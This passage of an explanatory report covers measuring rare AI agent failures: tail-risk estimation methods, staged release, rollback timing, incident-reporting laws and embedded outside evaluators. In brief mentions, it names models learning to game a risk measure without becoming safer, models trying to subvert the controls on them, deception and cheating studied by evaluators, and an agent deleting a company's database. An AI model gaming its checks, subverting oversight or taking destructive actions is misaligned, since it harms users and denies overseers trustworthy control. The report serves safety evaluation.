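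Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 and reduced the worst-case risk. But training a model against a measure of risk can make the measure less trustworthy, because the model may learn to score well without becoming safer. They therefore recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training.

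For the fleet of a million copies, the forecast would have to be extrapolated much further than anyone has tested. At the earlier assumption of 100 tool calls an hour, the fleet makes 4.3 × 10¹¹ calls in 180 days. Even a test of a million calls would have to be extrapolated by a factor of 430,000, while Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of about a thousand at most.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

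Importance sampling does not require extrapolating a line. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for the change. If a harmful answer is a thousand times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

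This method works only if the altered model can produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can, and often enough to appear in the sample. It also requires access to the model's parameters and a reliable way to judge harm. Even then, the estimate for one query is a poor guide to similar queries. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of giving a harmful answer. For an ordinary rewording, the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher.

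Testers without access to a model's parameters can estimate the probability of a rare failure in steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts that produced the most severe responses, searched for other prompts whose responses were at least as severe, and repeated the process. Multiplying the fractions kept at each step gives the probability of a response at the final level of severity. If each step kept a tenth, six steps would reach one in a million. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers.

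Their method doesn't assume a straight tail, but it needs milder responses that lead toward the severe ones. Answers can get longer gradually, but an agent may delete a database without first doing anything slightly worse than usual. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior happens in real use.

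These methods are still immature. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested ways of finding realistic examples of rare behavior, on behaviors simple enough to detect by matching text patterns. None of the methods was both efficient and faithful to how the model normally behaves.

### Staged release as a limit on exposure

A developer can also gather evidence in service by releasing a model to a few users at first. After *T* failure-free hours, the 95% bound on the failure rate is 3/*T*. If the developer would accept *m* expected failures in the next stage even at that rate, then:

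hours allowed in the next stage = *m* × *T* ÷ 3

The table starts from one million failure-free test hours and covers the case where no failure occurs in any stage. The last column shows the number of stages needed to reach 4.32 billion hours, the total that a million copies run in 180 days.

| Expected failures accepted per stage | Hours allowed in the first stage | Growth in total hours per stage | Stages needed |
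|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 million | 333% | 6 |
| 1 | 330,000 | 33% | 30 |
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 3.3% | 256 |
| 0.01 | 3,300 | 0.33% | About 2,500 |

Staged release can therefore support a limit on failures that a developer can tolerate several times, such as those in the severity ladder's substantial class, but not a limit on catastrophes, because the stages would have to grow too slowly. A developer who increased total exposure tenfold at each stage would be accepting up to 27 expected failures in the next stage.

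Releasing in small stages still helps against catastrophes because, as with CrowdStrike's updates, it limits how many machines or copies a shared fault can reach. This protection works even when the failure rate is unknown.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, starting on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The full system card followed on 9 July. If, for illustration, 10,000 copies had run throughout those 13 days, they would have logged about three million agent-hours. A million copies would log as many in about three hours. Trusted partners may also use a model differently from the public, which would make their hours weaker evidence about the next stage.

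### Rolling back a version

A developer that finds a dangerous fault can stop the model or return users to an earlier version. Like grounding an aircraft fleet, this ends exposure to the fault, and it can be much less disruptive because users may still have a working version. But the earlier version has its own faults, and a developer can't recall a model whose parameters people have already downloaded.

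The main difference from aviation is that AI fleets accumulate exposure much faster. The 737 MAX fleet flew about 340,000 hours in the 19 weeks between its two crashes. A million copies of an agent running at once would accumulate as many hours in about 20 minutes.

The table shows what could happen while a million copies keep running with a fault that causes a catastrophe at an illustrative rate of 10⁻⁷ per agent-hour. The two legal deadlines are for reporting an incident, and a developer could stop the model sooner.

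| Time before the copies stop | Agent-hours | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 78 minutes, as with the CrowdStrike update | 1.3 million | 0.13 |
| 72 hours, New York's reporting deadline | 72 million | 7.2 |
| 15 days, California's reporting deadline | 360 million | 36 |
| 60 days, an illustrative delay in noticing | 1.44 billion | 144 |

Under EASA's relation between risk and repair time, each aircraft could fly for 1,500 hours at this rate before being repaired. If a million copies each ran that long, the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet would be 150. To keep the expected number to 0.01, the developer would have to stop every copy within six minutes.

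No committee could meet that deadline, so the developer would need to decide in advance which signals should stop the copies automatically. Automatic stops would cause some unnecessary shutdowns. They also wouldn't undo completed actions, such as the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database, or help when the first sign of a fault is that every copy fails.

### Incident reports and outside evaluators

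California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could make the count of serious incidents more complete, but only for incidents that developers notice. Reports limited to critical incidents also omit milder failures and near misses, and calculating an incident rate from the reports would still require knowing how many hours the agents had run.

Evaluators working inside the companies are better placed to find out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received equipment and workspace from Anthropic, and that the company could require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

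In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

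This access covers a gap in ordinary outside testing, which often examines only a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. The tests also don't show what happens when companies use unreleased models internally, or whether the companies' monitors cover all of that use.

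The evaluators' independence has limits. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of organizations but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers couldn't check the reasoning.

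None of these assessments is meant to measure a fleet's exposure. Companies may also be reluctant to publish it, because total agent-hours would give competitors some idea of how much computing a company uses. Anthropic, for example, considers information about computing commercially sensitive. An embedded evaluator could get around this by publishing the exposure only to the nearest power of ten, along with a count of incidents in each severity class. The British regulators derived their limit from an accident rate that was no more precise than this.
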